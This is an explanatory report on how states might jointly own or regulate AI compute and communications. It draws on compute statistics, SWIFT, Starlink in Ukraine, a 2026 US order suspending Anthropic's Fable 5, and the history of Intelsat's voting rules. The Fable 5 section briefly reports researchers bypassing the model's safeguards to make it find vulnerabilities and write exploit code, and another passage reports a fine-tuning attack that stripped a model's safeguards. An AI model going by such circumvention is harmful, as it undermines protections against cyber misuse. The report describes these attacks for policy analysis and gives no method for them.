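# Shared international communications and computing infrastructure for governing AI

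## What shared infrastructure for AI would be

Shared infrastructure for AI means networks, data centres or communication channels that several states jointly own, run or make binding rules for. A group of governments might buy a data centre and divide its capacity. They might instead leave all data centres in private hands and agree on rules for their use, or only keep a secure line open for warnings about an AI accident. In each case governments act on the physical systems that AI needs, whereas most existing AI law applies to the companies that build models or the organisations that use them.

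### What AI runs on

Today's leading AI systems are models that learn from huge amounts of text, images and other data. During this training, computers repeatedly adjust a set of numbers called parameters or weights. These weights make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from September 2026, took about 940 septillion calculations to train (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros), by the highest estimate in the database that Our World in Data describes. Using a model after training, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but a popular model answers requests from hundreds of millions of people.

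Compute, the computing power for both jobs, comes from specialised chips. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Because chips differ in speed, analysts express totals in "H100-equivalents", based on the H100, a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia.

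An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of these chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet a little over two metres tall holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, so it needs liquid cooling. At the largest site Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the computers alone draw 1,246 megawatts.

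Where these data centres can be built therefore depends mostly on electricity. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need between 20 and 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but about 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. France could host a few of the largest sites, but it would need a vast expansion of its power supply to match American capacity.

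Distance from users matters much less. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A data centre in one country can therefore serve customers almost anywhere through undersea and overland cables, or by satellite where cables do not reach. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), although two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. Cables can also connect data centres to each other. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky expects that companies may connect several sites with fibre-optic cable to train one model if no single power plant can supply enough electricity.

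### Three things that states can share

*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) adapts a scheme from the study of the internet. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which includes chips, data centres and energy. The middle layer is models and software, and the top is the social layer, where people and organisations use AI. In this framework, California's law on frontier developers belongs to the middle layer, and the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk applications belong to the top. Shared infrastructure belongs to the bottom layer, though decisions about who gets chips also affect which models anyone can build.

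States can own facilities together. In Europe, the EuroHPC initiative already pools publicly funded supercomputers for broad access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites it alongside the American National AI Research Resource. The economic case for going further is that states can split the cost of training. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, point out in their proposal *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training is a large expense that stays the same whether the model serves one country or thirty, so states that split it can afford a model that none of them could afford alone.

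Joint owners of compute have to divide it, which joint owners of a dataset or a set of weights mostly don't. When one member uses an hour of chip time, the others can't use it, whereas any number of members can hold a copy of the same weights. A shared data centre therefore needs a rule for dividing its capacity from the day it opens. Existing public facilities are also small. Jupiter, Germany's flagship public supercomputer, has 24,000 chips according to Abecassis and colleagues, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s.

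A cheaper option is for governments to agree on rules for facilities that others own. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits without owning the satellites. A counterpart for AI might require data-centre companies to report very large training runs or admit inspectors. Garrido-Merchán separates the resource that a group holds from the work of governing it, such as deciding who belongs, monitoring use and punishing violations. Governments can do much of this governing work without buying any chips, but they depend on one another to enforce the rules, since each state has police and courts only on its own territory.

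Governments can also share communication channels. A crisis channel is a link they agree on in advance for urgent warnings and questions, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It needs trained staff and secure equipment, but hardly any compute. It gives neither side any power over the other's data centres, so two rivals that would never build a data centre together may still want a crisis channel.

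Early ideas for an international AI project drew on older scientific and military ventures. Member states jointly fund and govern CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites that belong to others. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was the model for a crash programme under government control. Epoch AI considers it a poor comparison, because satellites can spot the cooling equipment of a giant data centre, which makes secrecy on that scale hard to keep. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (March 2025), Forethought considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work that people do. It argued that because the main uses of AGI would probably be commercial, a closer model was Intelsat, the organisation through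 which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network from 1964. Forethought claimed only that governments should include Intelsat among the models they consider, whether or not a joint AGI project turns out to be a good idea.

### Owner, operator, rule-maker and user

Intelsat's member states governed the system, an American company managed it for the first fifteen years, and outside contractors developed the technology. Discussions of "international control" of AI tend to confuse such roles, and a simple hypothetical facility helps to distinguish them.

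Suppose that eight governments pay for a data centre in Canada. Their joint company is the owner. It has legal title to the buildings and chips, and it bears the profit or loss. The company hires a cloud firm as the operator, whose engineers hold the administrator passwords, replace broken chips and can switch any machine off. A council of ministers from the eight states is the rule-maker. It decides who may apply for computing time, which kinds of training are off limits and when a user loses access. The users are whoever gets the time, perhaps a university group in Seoul or a start-up from Lyon that trains a model at the site and takes the weights home.

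Problems arise where one body's formal power depends on something another body controls. The council can forbid a dangerous training run, but it won't learn of a violation unless the operator reports what the machines are doing or someone else can check. The joint company owns every chip on the site, but it has no claim to the start-up's model unless the contract gives it one. The operator could cut off all the users, and its home government might order it to. Canada is the host state, the country where a shared facility is located. Its laws apply to the site and its grid supplies the power, even if it has one of the smallest stakes in the company.

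Commercial data centres already divide ownership, use and development among different companies. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the second-largest AI data centre by compute on Epoch AI's list, Oracle is the owner, OpenAI is the user and Crusoe is developing the campus. American and Texan authorities make the public rules, and private contracts settle much of the rest. Such arrangements are common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud providers. A treaty would therefore have to place duties on both data centre owners and developers to cover the companies that can switch off the machines as well as two of the leading developers of frontier models.

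A company's headquarters and its buildings may also be in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries have a position in each. Switzerland has nine positions through companies headquartered there but only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its own companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of link is enough by itself to establish government control. The founders of a shared data centre therefore have to settle the operator's nationality as well as the data centre's location.

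### Who holds compute today

Abecassis and colleagues wrote in a November 2025 blueprint that the United States controlled about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the count, covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity and gives its national figures as shares of "our dataset", not of world capacity. The blueprint's chart, which shows the G7 countries and China, adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI reports 17.1 million worldwide.

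A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to trace where chips go. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries together have the remaining 18% or so. The American lead appears to be growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, gives the United States 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but this overstates its share of compute because it relies heavily on weaker chips.

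Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned roughly a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

| Measure | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known large clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
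| Compute by the country where chips ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute by the nationality of the corporate owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five largest firms only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

China's figure is the least certain because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Even with smuggled and rented chips included, China would have far less computing capacity than the United States.

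Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. They total a little over a third of the world figure that Stanford HAI reports. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes to other users, though the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. Rules that covered only the training of frontier models would therefore apply to a minority of the world's AI chips now.

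These shares can date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so recent purchases soon outweigh older stock. For now, a joint project without the United States and China could draw on less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. Its members' governments could commit even less, because American companies own some of the data centres on their territory.

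## How control of infrastructure gives control over its users

Whoever controls a system that others depend on can exclude them, observe what they do, or set conditions on their access. In the hypothetical data centre in Canada, the operator's engineers could exclude the university group in Seoul by deleting its account. The group's training run would stop, and the project would be over unless the group could find thousands of chips elsewhere. The engineers could instead observe the group by reading the machines' logs to learn when it trains its models and on how many chips. Or the council of ministers could make access conditional by renewing the account only if the group lets inspectors test its model for dangerous abilities.

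To enforce conditions on the use of its infrastructure, a controller needs to be able to both observe users and exclude them. A ban on some kind of research has little effect if nobody can detect the research, or if a group can continue it after the operator finds out. Imposing conditions also usually benefits a controller more than excluding users, because an excluded user pays no fees, leaves no logs and has no further reason to comply. A controller therefore gains most when the threat of exclusion is enough to make users comply.

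### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states have this kind of power over many others. It describes the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. A new bank gains most by connecting where other banks already are, so the best-connected nodes attract still more connections, until a few hubs carry most of the traffic. No bank can easily leave a hub by itself, because leaving is worthwhile only if many others leave too. Businesses create hubs to save money, usually without intending to coerce anyone. But every hub or its operator falls under some state's jurisdiction, and that state may be able to give the operator orders.

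Farrell and Newman distinguish two effects. In the chokepoint effect, a state limits or penalises other people's use of a hub. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for easy surveillance, a state collects the information that passes through it. The target of exclusion notices at once, whereas surveillance can go on for years without the users' knowledge, so it need not drive them away.

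A state can control a hub's users only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and laws and agencies that can compel the operator. According to Farrell and Newman, about 300 cables carry 97% of internet traffic between continents, and American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. The US government used this position for surveillance, for example through PRISM, which compelled technology companies to hand over foreigners' records. It largely refrained from cutting other countries off, because successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests and had few legal means of making technology companies exclude anyone.

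Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected dependence to run in both directions and the imbalances to shrink as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman dispute this with two case studies, bank messaging and the internet, which they call a "plausibility probe". The cases show that states can use hubs as weapons, but two are too few to establish how often the targets give in.

### SWIFT

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages banks use to tell each other to make payments, but the money itself moves through other systems. A group of European and American banks opened SWIFT in 1973 because they feared depending on a rival network that a single New York bank, now Citibank, was developing. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and it carried 6.5 billion messages a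 year.

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by its member institutions and run by their representatives. The central banks of the G10, a group of wealthy economies, oversee it, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. They mainly check that the system is secure and reliable. Governments have decided which countries' banks may use it.

Governments sought SWIFT's data before they tried to exclude anyone from its network. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for its records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. Some Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, but Farrell and Newman found that the dominant coalition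 in EU politics quietly accepted the programme as long as Washington shared the results.

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving them, and in March the EU prohibited it from serving the banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected those banks that year. Iran then moved money through exchange houses, front companies and foreign banks, at higher cost. US prosecutors later charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, with helping Iran access billions of dollars in oil revenue. Iran's foreign minister made ending the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after the deal.

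When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU opposed disconnecting Iranian banks from SWIFT a second time. Under threat of American sanctions, SWIFT cut off key Iranian banks anyway, though it said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran outside the usual channels. It completed one transaction before its shareholders closed it in 2023. Farrell and Newman thought that Washington might have struggled to force the first disconnection, in 2012, if Europe had been united against it. The events of 2018 suggest that one government can force an operator to cut off users if it can punish the operator severely.

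Western politicians discussed removing Russia from SWIFT in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and the Russian central bank began to build its own messaging system, SPFS. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. In June it added three more, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which it had spared in March because European buyers needed it to pay for energy. The disconnected banks could still use SPFS within Russia. For foreign trade, Russian companies turned to banks that still had access to SWIFT, to intermediaries in third countries and to payments in Chinese yuan. It is hard to say how much damage the loss of SWIFT did by itself, since Western governments also froze assets and barred many of the same banks from other dealings.

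SWIFT's founders made it a cooperative so that no competitor could control them. Joint ownership protected them from Citibank, but it did not protect Iranian and Russian users from the governments with power over the operator. States that jointly owned a data centre would face the same problem unless their treaty limited what the host state and the operator's home government could order.

### Starlink in Ukraine

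A private operator may restrict service without a government's order. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's armed forces within weeks of the 2022 invasion. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this to say that coverage there had never been on. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine, including areas near Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the same period. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

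In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. Ukraine could do little about SpaceX's decisions, because no other service offered similar coverage and SpaceX had no treaty obligation to provide service. The US Department of Defense signed a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine in 2023, which made supply depend less on Musk's goodwill. The founders of a shared data centre could go further by specifying in the operator's contract who may order a shutdown, on what grounds and with how much notice.

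### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government used its jurisdiction over a company to deny foreigners a frontier model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to deny both versions to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

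Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had signed the letter. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. He cited export-control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

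Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing it for almost nineteen. Some Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, waited longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

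Anthropic and the government explained the order differently. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, then gave other models the same task, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that this kind of letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

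The government soon replaced exclusion with conditional access. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) explains that the exemption covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) described the release as confined to the United States.

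Anthropic accepted conditions too. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models before release, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing capacity for government tests. Some of this extended its existing work. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary mostly in name, because companies join it under threat. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside it.

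Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that Washington lacked the means to make American internet companies cut other people off. The episode also dates that finding, because export-control law now seems to provide the means for AI models, though its legal footing is open to challenge. Two members of Congress from each party wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They noted that he had apparently relied on a rule about military intelligence, and asked whether he had bypassed a process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies.

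### What the controller needs

These cases suggest that control of infrastructure gives control over its users under four conditions, some of which AI meets better than others. The users must need the service, they must have no good substitute, the controller must be able to detect breaches, and everyone whose consent is necessary must agree to act.

Many users need frontier models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short for most customers to build much around it, and they could go back to the models they had used the week before. Suddenly losing every American model would be a much harder test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* nevertheless concluded that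 the United States had shown it was willing and able to deny foreigners access, and compared this chokepoint to China's control of magnets.

Substitutes for a particular model appear quickly. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions but reversed course in July, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the reversal to competition. A rival that can force a developer to soften its commercial terms can also weaken its political ones, unless the same government controls both companies. Compute is harder to replace, because most of it is in the United States and a country that loses access to it can't build large data centres in a few weeks.

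Using a chokepoint also gives people a reason to build substitutes. Farrell and Newman report that China reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after Washington cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers. They expect the greatest danger to American power to come from allies, who are better placed than adversaries to build alternative hubs. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), they argue that the United States now has to defend itself against other powers that have their own chokepoints.

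An AI company that runs a model on its own machines can record that someone used the service, what they asked and what the model answered, which may include source code and business plans. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, but it could not tell which users were foreign. Without identity checks, an operator given an order that depends on users' nationality must either break the order or cut off everyone.

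Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. A government can order a company to stop selling to a country, but it needs customs inspectors, informants or technical off-switches to enforce the order once the chips are sold.

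Agreement was easy in June 2026 because one cabinet secretary could act alone against a company in his own country. If eight governments had to approve a shutdown, they would be slower to stop a dangerous training run, but no single member could cut off the others over an unrelated dispute. They would also need the cooperation of suppliers outside the group. The US government could restrain Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month, but it had no such power over the Chinese developer of Kimi.

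### Openly released weights

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give up most of their power over users. The model runs on the user's own machines, so the developer has no account to close and sees none of the requests. A licence may still set conditions, but the developer has to discover a violation by other means and then sue. Governments also cannot recall copies that are already in many countries. Farrell and Newman similarly argue that no hub controls the oil market because oil has so many sellers.

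The House members asked Lutnick in their letter whether open-weight models that anyone could still use had the ability that worried him in Fable 5. If they did, the order inconvenienced Anthropic's customers without keeping the ability from an attacker. Where open models lag behind the frontier, excluding foreigners can still delay their access to new abilities, but only until the open models catch up.

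Gomes argues that restricting open weights may make AI less safe by pushing people towards smuggled chips, informal channels and providers outside Western regulation. He notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can strip the safeguards from closed models too. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues used ten examples and less than 20 cents to compromise a model offered through OpenAI's own service. But OpenAI can close the account and delete the altered model, while nobody can delete an open-weight model from a stranger's computer. Gomes shows that people evade restrictions but doesn't measure how much AI use has become hidden as a result, so his evidence isn't enough to tell whether restrictions reduce the total risk.

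Whoever controls compute keeps some power over the use of even open models. Small models run on ordinary computers, so data centre operators can't control their use, but the largest need specialised chips, and many countries have few or none. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in which only 30 countries had commercial cloud sites with the graphics chips that AI uses. The United States and China had 49 of these sites between them, and the rest of the world had 52. A start-up in a country without such sites can download a large model for free, but it has to rent machines to run it, and their owner can refuse.

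## Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite network

From 1964 to 2001, governments and the telephone companies they chose jointly owned a worldwide network of communications satellites. Their organisation, Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization), is a close precedent for a shared AI facility. Its members bought expensive equipment together, paid to use it and voted according to the size of their investment. One member also started with nearly all the technology.

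A communications satellite relays radio signals between earth stations, which are large antennas on the ground. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in one day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. Three of these geostationary satellites can cover most of the world. Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky, so a network needs many more of them, and the antennas have to follow them.

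### Why Washington shared its lead

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a field in which American companies were ahead. According to Forethought, the US government also hoped the satellites would give it influence in developing countries, and it wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States and planned its own satellite system, which would probably have used lower orbits and served the busy routes to Europe.

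Some US senators wanted the government to own the American part of the system, while others favoured the telephone companies. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* was a compromise that authorised a private, profit-making company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone companies could own up to half of it and elected six of its fifteen directors. Other shareholders elected six more, and the President appointed three. The President also supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, and NASA sold the company rocket launches. The act committed the United States to a system built with other countries and open to poorer ones.

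The United States could launch satellites alone, but an international telephone call needs equipment at both ends. Foreign governments would have to build earth stations or let Americans build them, and they had votes on the use of radio frequencies. In February 1964 American officials prepared to meet European governments in Rome. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) described some European participation as desirable if the system was to cover its costs. The officials thought American bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. They also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the first one.

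Forethought stresses that the United States committed to sharing the system before consulting its partners and without much pressure from them. The decision was American, but the Europeans influenced how the system was shared. COMSAT wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, but documents published by the US State Department show that the European governments refused, and that the Americans gave way and sent a delegation to meet them. The Europeans also disliked a plan for the Pentagon to share the satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system if half of it was reserved for the American military. The military eventually built separate satellites.

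Washington had also invited the Soviet Union to talks, but it did not join Intelsat. When Moscow accepted the invitation in February 1964, the State Department's legal adviser suggested waiting until June, when an agreement with Europe would be far enough along to make Soviet participation less risky. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* reports that diplomats told the Soviet side that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

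### What the members owned and paid for

In August 1964, two years after the American act, the negotiators finished an interim agreement, a treaty that starts an organisation quickly and commits its members to negotiate permanent terms later. It needed only two governments' signatures to take effect. A second document, the Special Agreement, covered money and contracts. Each government either signed it or named a telecommunications body to do so, and the United States named COMSAT.

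Both texts appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota, a percentage, set its share of the costs, property and votes. The treaty's cost estimate for the system was $200 million, so Britain's 8.4% quota committed it to $16.8 million. Members could decline to contribute to spending above the estimate, but the quota of any member that declined would shrink as others paid more.

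Intelsat's members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Earth stations belonged to whoever built them, but no station could connect until Intelsat's governing committee had approved it. This gave the committee a chokepoint, since an antenna was worth very little without permission to use the satellites.

Members paid for their use of the satellites separately from their investment in them. The committee set a charge per unit of satellite capacity that was meant to recover the building costs, pay a return on capital and cover the running costs. Members received credit for the capital part of this income in proportion to their quotas. A country that used the satellites heavily relative to its quota therefore paid more than it got back, while one with little traffic could profit from other countries' calls.

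COMSAT managed the system. Its engineers designed the programme, prepared the budgets and chose contractors, though it needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. The committee was supposed to direct COMSAT, but COMSAT was the largest owner and the committee's most powerful member, and its vice president, John Johnson, was the chairman.

The treaty required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price. If two bids were equally good, it had to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only in equipment for Intelsat's own satellites. But American companies won most of the work because they had started earlier and could build on NASA's research. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat spent 92% of its money there.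 The allies got a say in the system, a return on their investment and access to technical information, but little of the manufacturing.

### Who could outvote whom

Intelsat used weighted voting. Each member's votes equalled its quota, so the nineteen countries listed in the treaty's annex had 100 votes between them. Under the annex, the United States had 61.0 votes, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0 each.

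Later members could together hold no more than 17% of the votes, and each founder's share shrank proportionally to make room for them. The table shows the founders' original shares and what those shares would have been if later members had taken the full 17%.

| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes with newcomers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
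| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The American starting share was 61.0% under the treaty, but Forethought gives it as 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits. The share could fall to 83% of its starting value. From 61.0%, that is 50.6%, close to the 50.5% minimum that Forethought reports. From 60.1%, it is 49.9%, which would have cost the United States its majority.

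Routine decisions required only a simple majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could pass them with its own votes. But a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5 votes attended.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed a supermajority of at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, the charge for using the system and COMSAT's fee as manager. The United States was the largest member and started with 61 votes, so a proposal initially needed 73.5 to pass. The other eighteen countries had 39 votes between them, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States, which needed at least 12.5 of their votes.

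If all fifteen European states opposed a new charge, the proposal would fail, because the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5 votes, four too few to pass it. The Europeans could block it only if they stayed together. Britain, France or West Germany alone could let the proposal through by changing sides, and so could Italy and Switzerland together, with 4.2 votes.

On some matters the Europeans could only delay a decision. If the committee did not agree within 60 days, the number of extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. This rule covered the choice of satellites for the first global network and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. The Europeans could still indefinitely block decisions on the charge for use and COMSAT's fee, which the rule did not cover.

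Newcomers weakened the European veto further. Once they had about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could pass any proposal without a European vote, provided that the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan all had seats on the committee and supported it. This may not have been anyone's plan, but it shows that a fixed threshold that protects a group at the founding can stop protecting it as the organisation grows.

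In *Commercial Space* (2025), a special issue of the space history magazine *Quest*, the former Intelsat official Joseph Pelton recalls that COMSAT needed the agreement of at least three other members, whatever their shares. The 1964 treaty contains no such rule. It set the requirement in votes rather than members, so the support of Britain and France was enough.

Pelton also describes an early dispute over which satellite to build first. NASA needed satellite links to its ships in the Atlantic during crewed space flights and offered to pay for a slightly improved version of the first satellite. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many more European countries could use. The committee built NASA's satellite first. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but this is weak evidence of agreement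 because a member who expects to lose has little reason to force a vote.

### Early Bird and global coverage

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit on 6 April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls at once or one television channel across the Atlantic. Pelton estimates in Quest that this was more calls than all the world's undersea telephone cables combined could carry. The treaty had set late 1967 as the target for basic global coverage. Intelsat achieved that coverage in 1969, about two years late but in time to broadcast the moon landing.

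Larger satellites and better digital methods brought costs down. Intelsat first charged $64,000 a year for a telephone circuit. It halved the charge after its third generation of satellites entered service, and by the early 1980s the charge was about $10,000, even though general prices had more than doubled. In 1982 the system supported more than 25,000 circuits. It also let countries in South America and Africa call each other directly, rather than through North America and Europe as before.

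Forethought argues that the joint project also let Washington steer the technology towards geostationary satellites. These needed simpler ground equipment than the satellites AT&T was developing, so they suited poor countries and the American military. But the treaty was only part of the reason, because Congress had already put COMSAT in charge of the American effort, and COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before Intelsat existed. In February 1964, the State Department still expected COMSAT to choose between geostationary and lower orbits the following year. Early Bird's success may have done as much as any vote to settle the choice of orbit.

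### The permanent agreement

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent terms by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. Members hoped the new treaty would take effect by January 1970, but they needed three conferences and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia, and it took effect only in February 1973. The interim terms continued until then, giving the United States a majority of the votes for three more years. According to Forethought, American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

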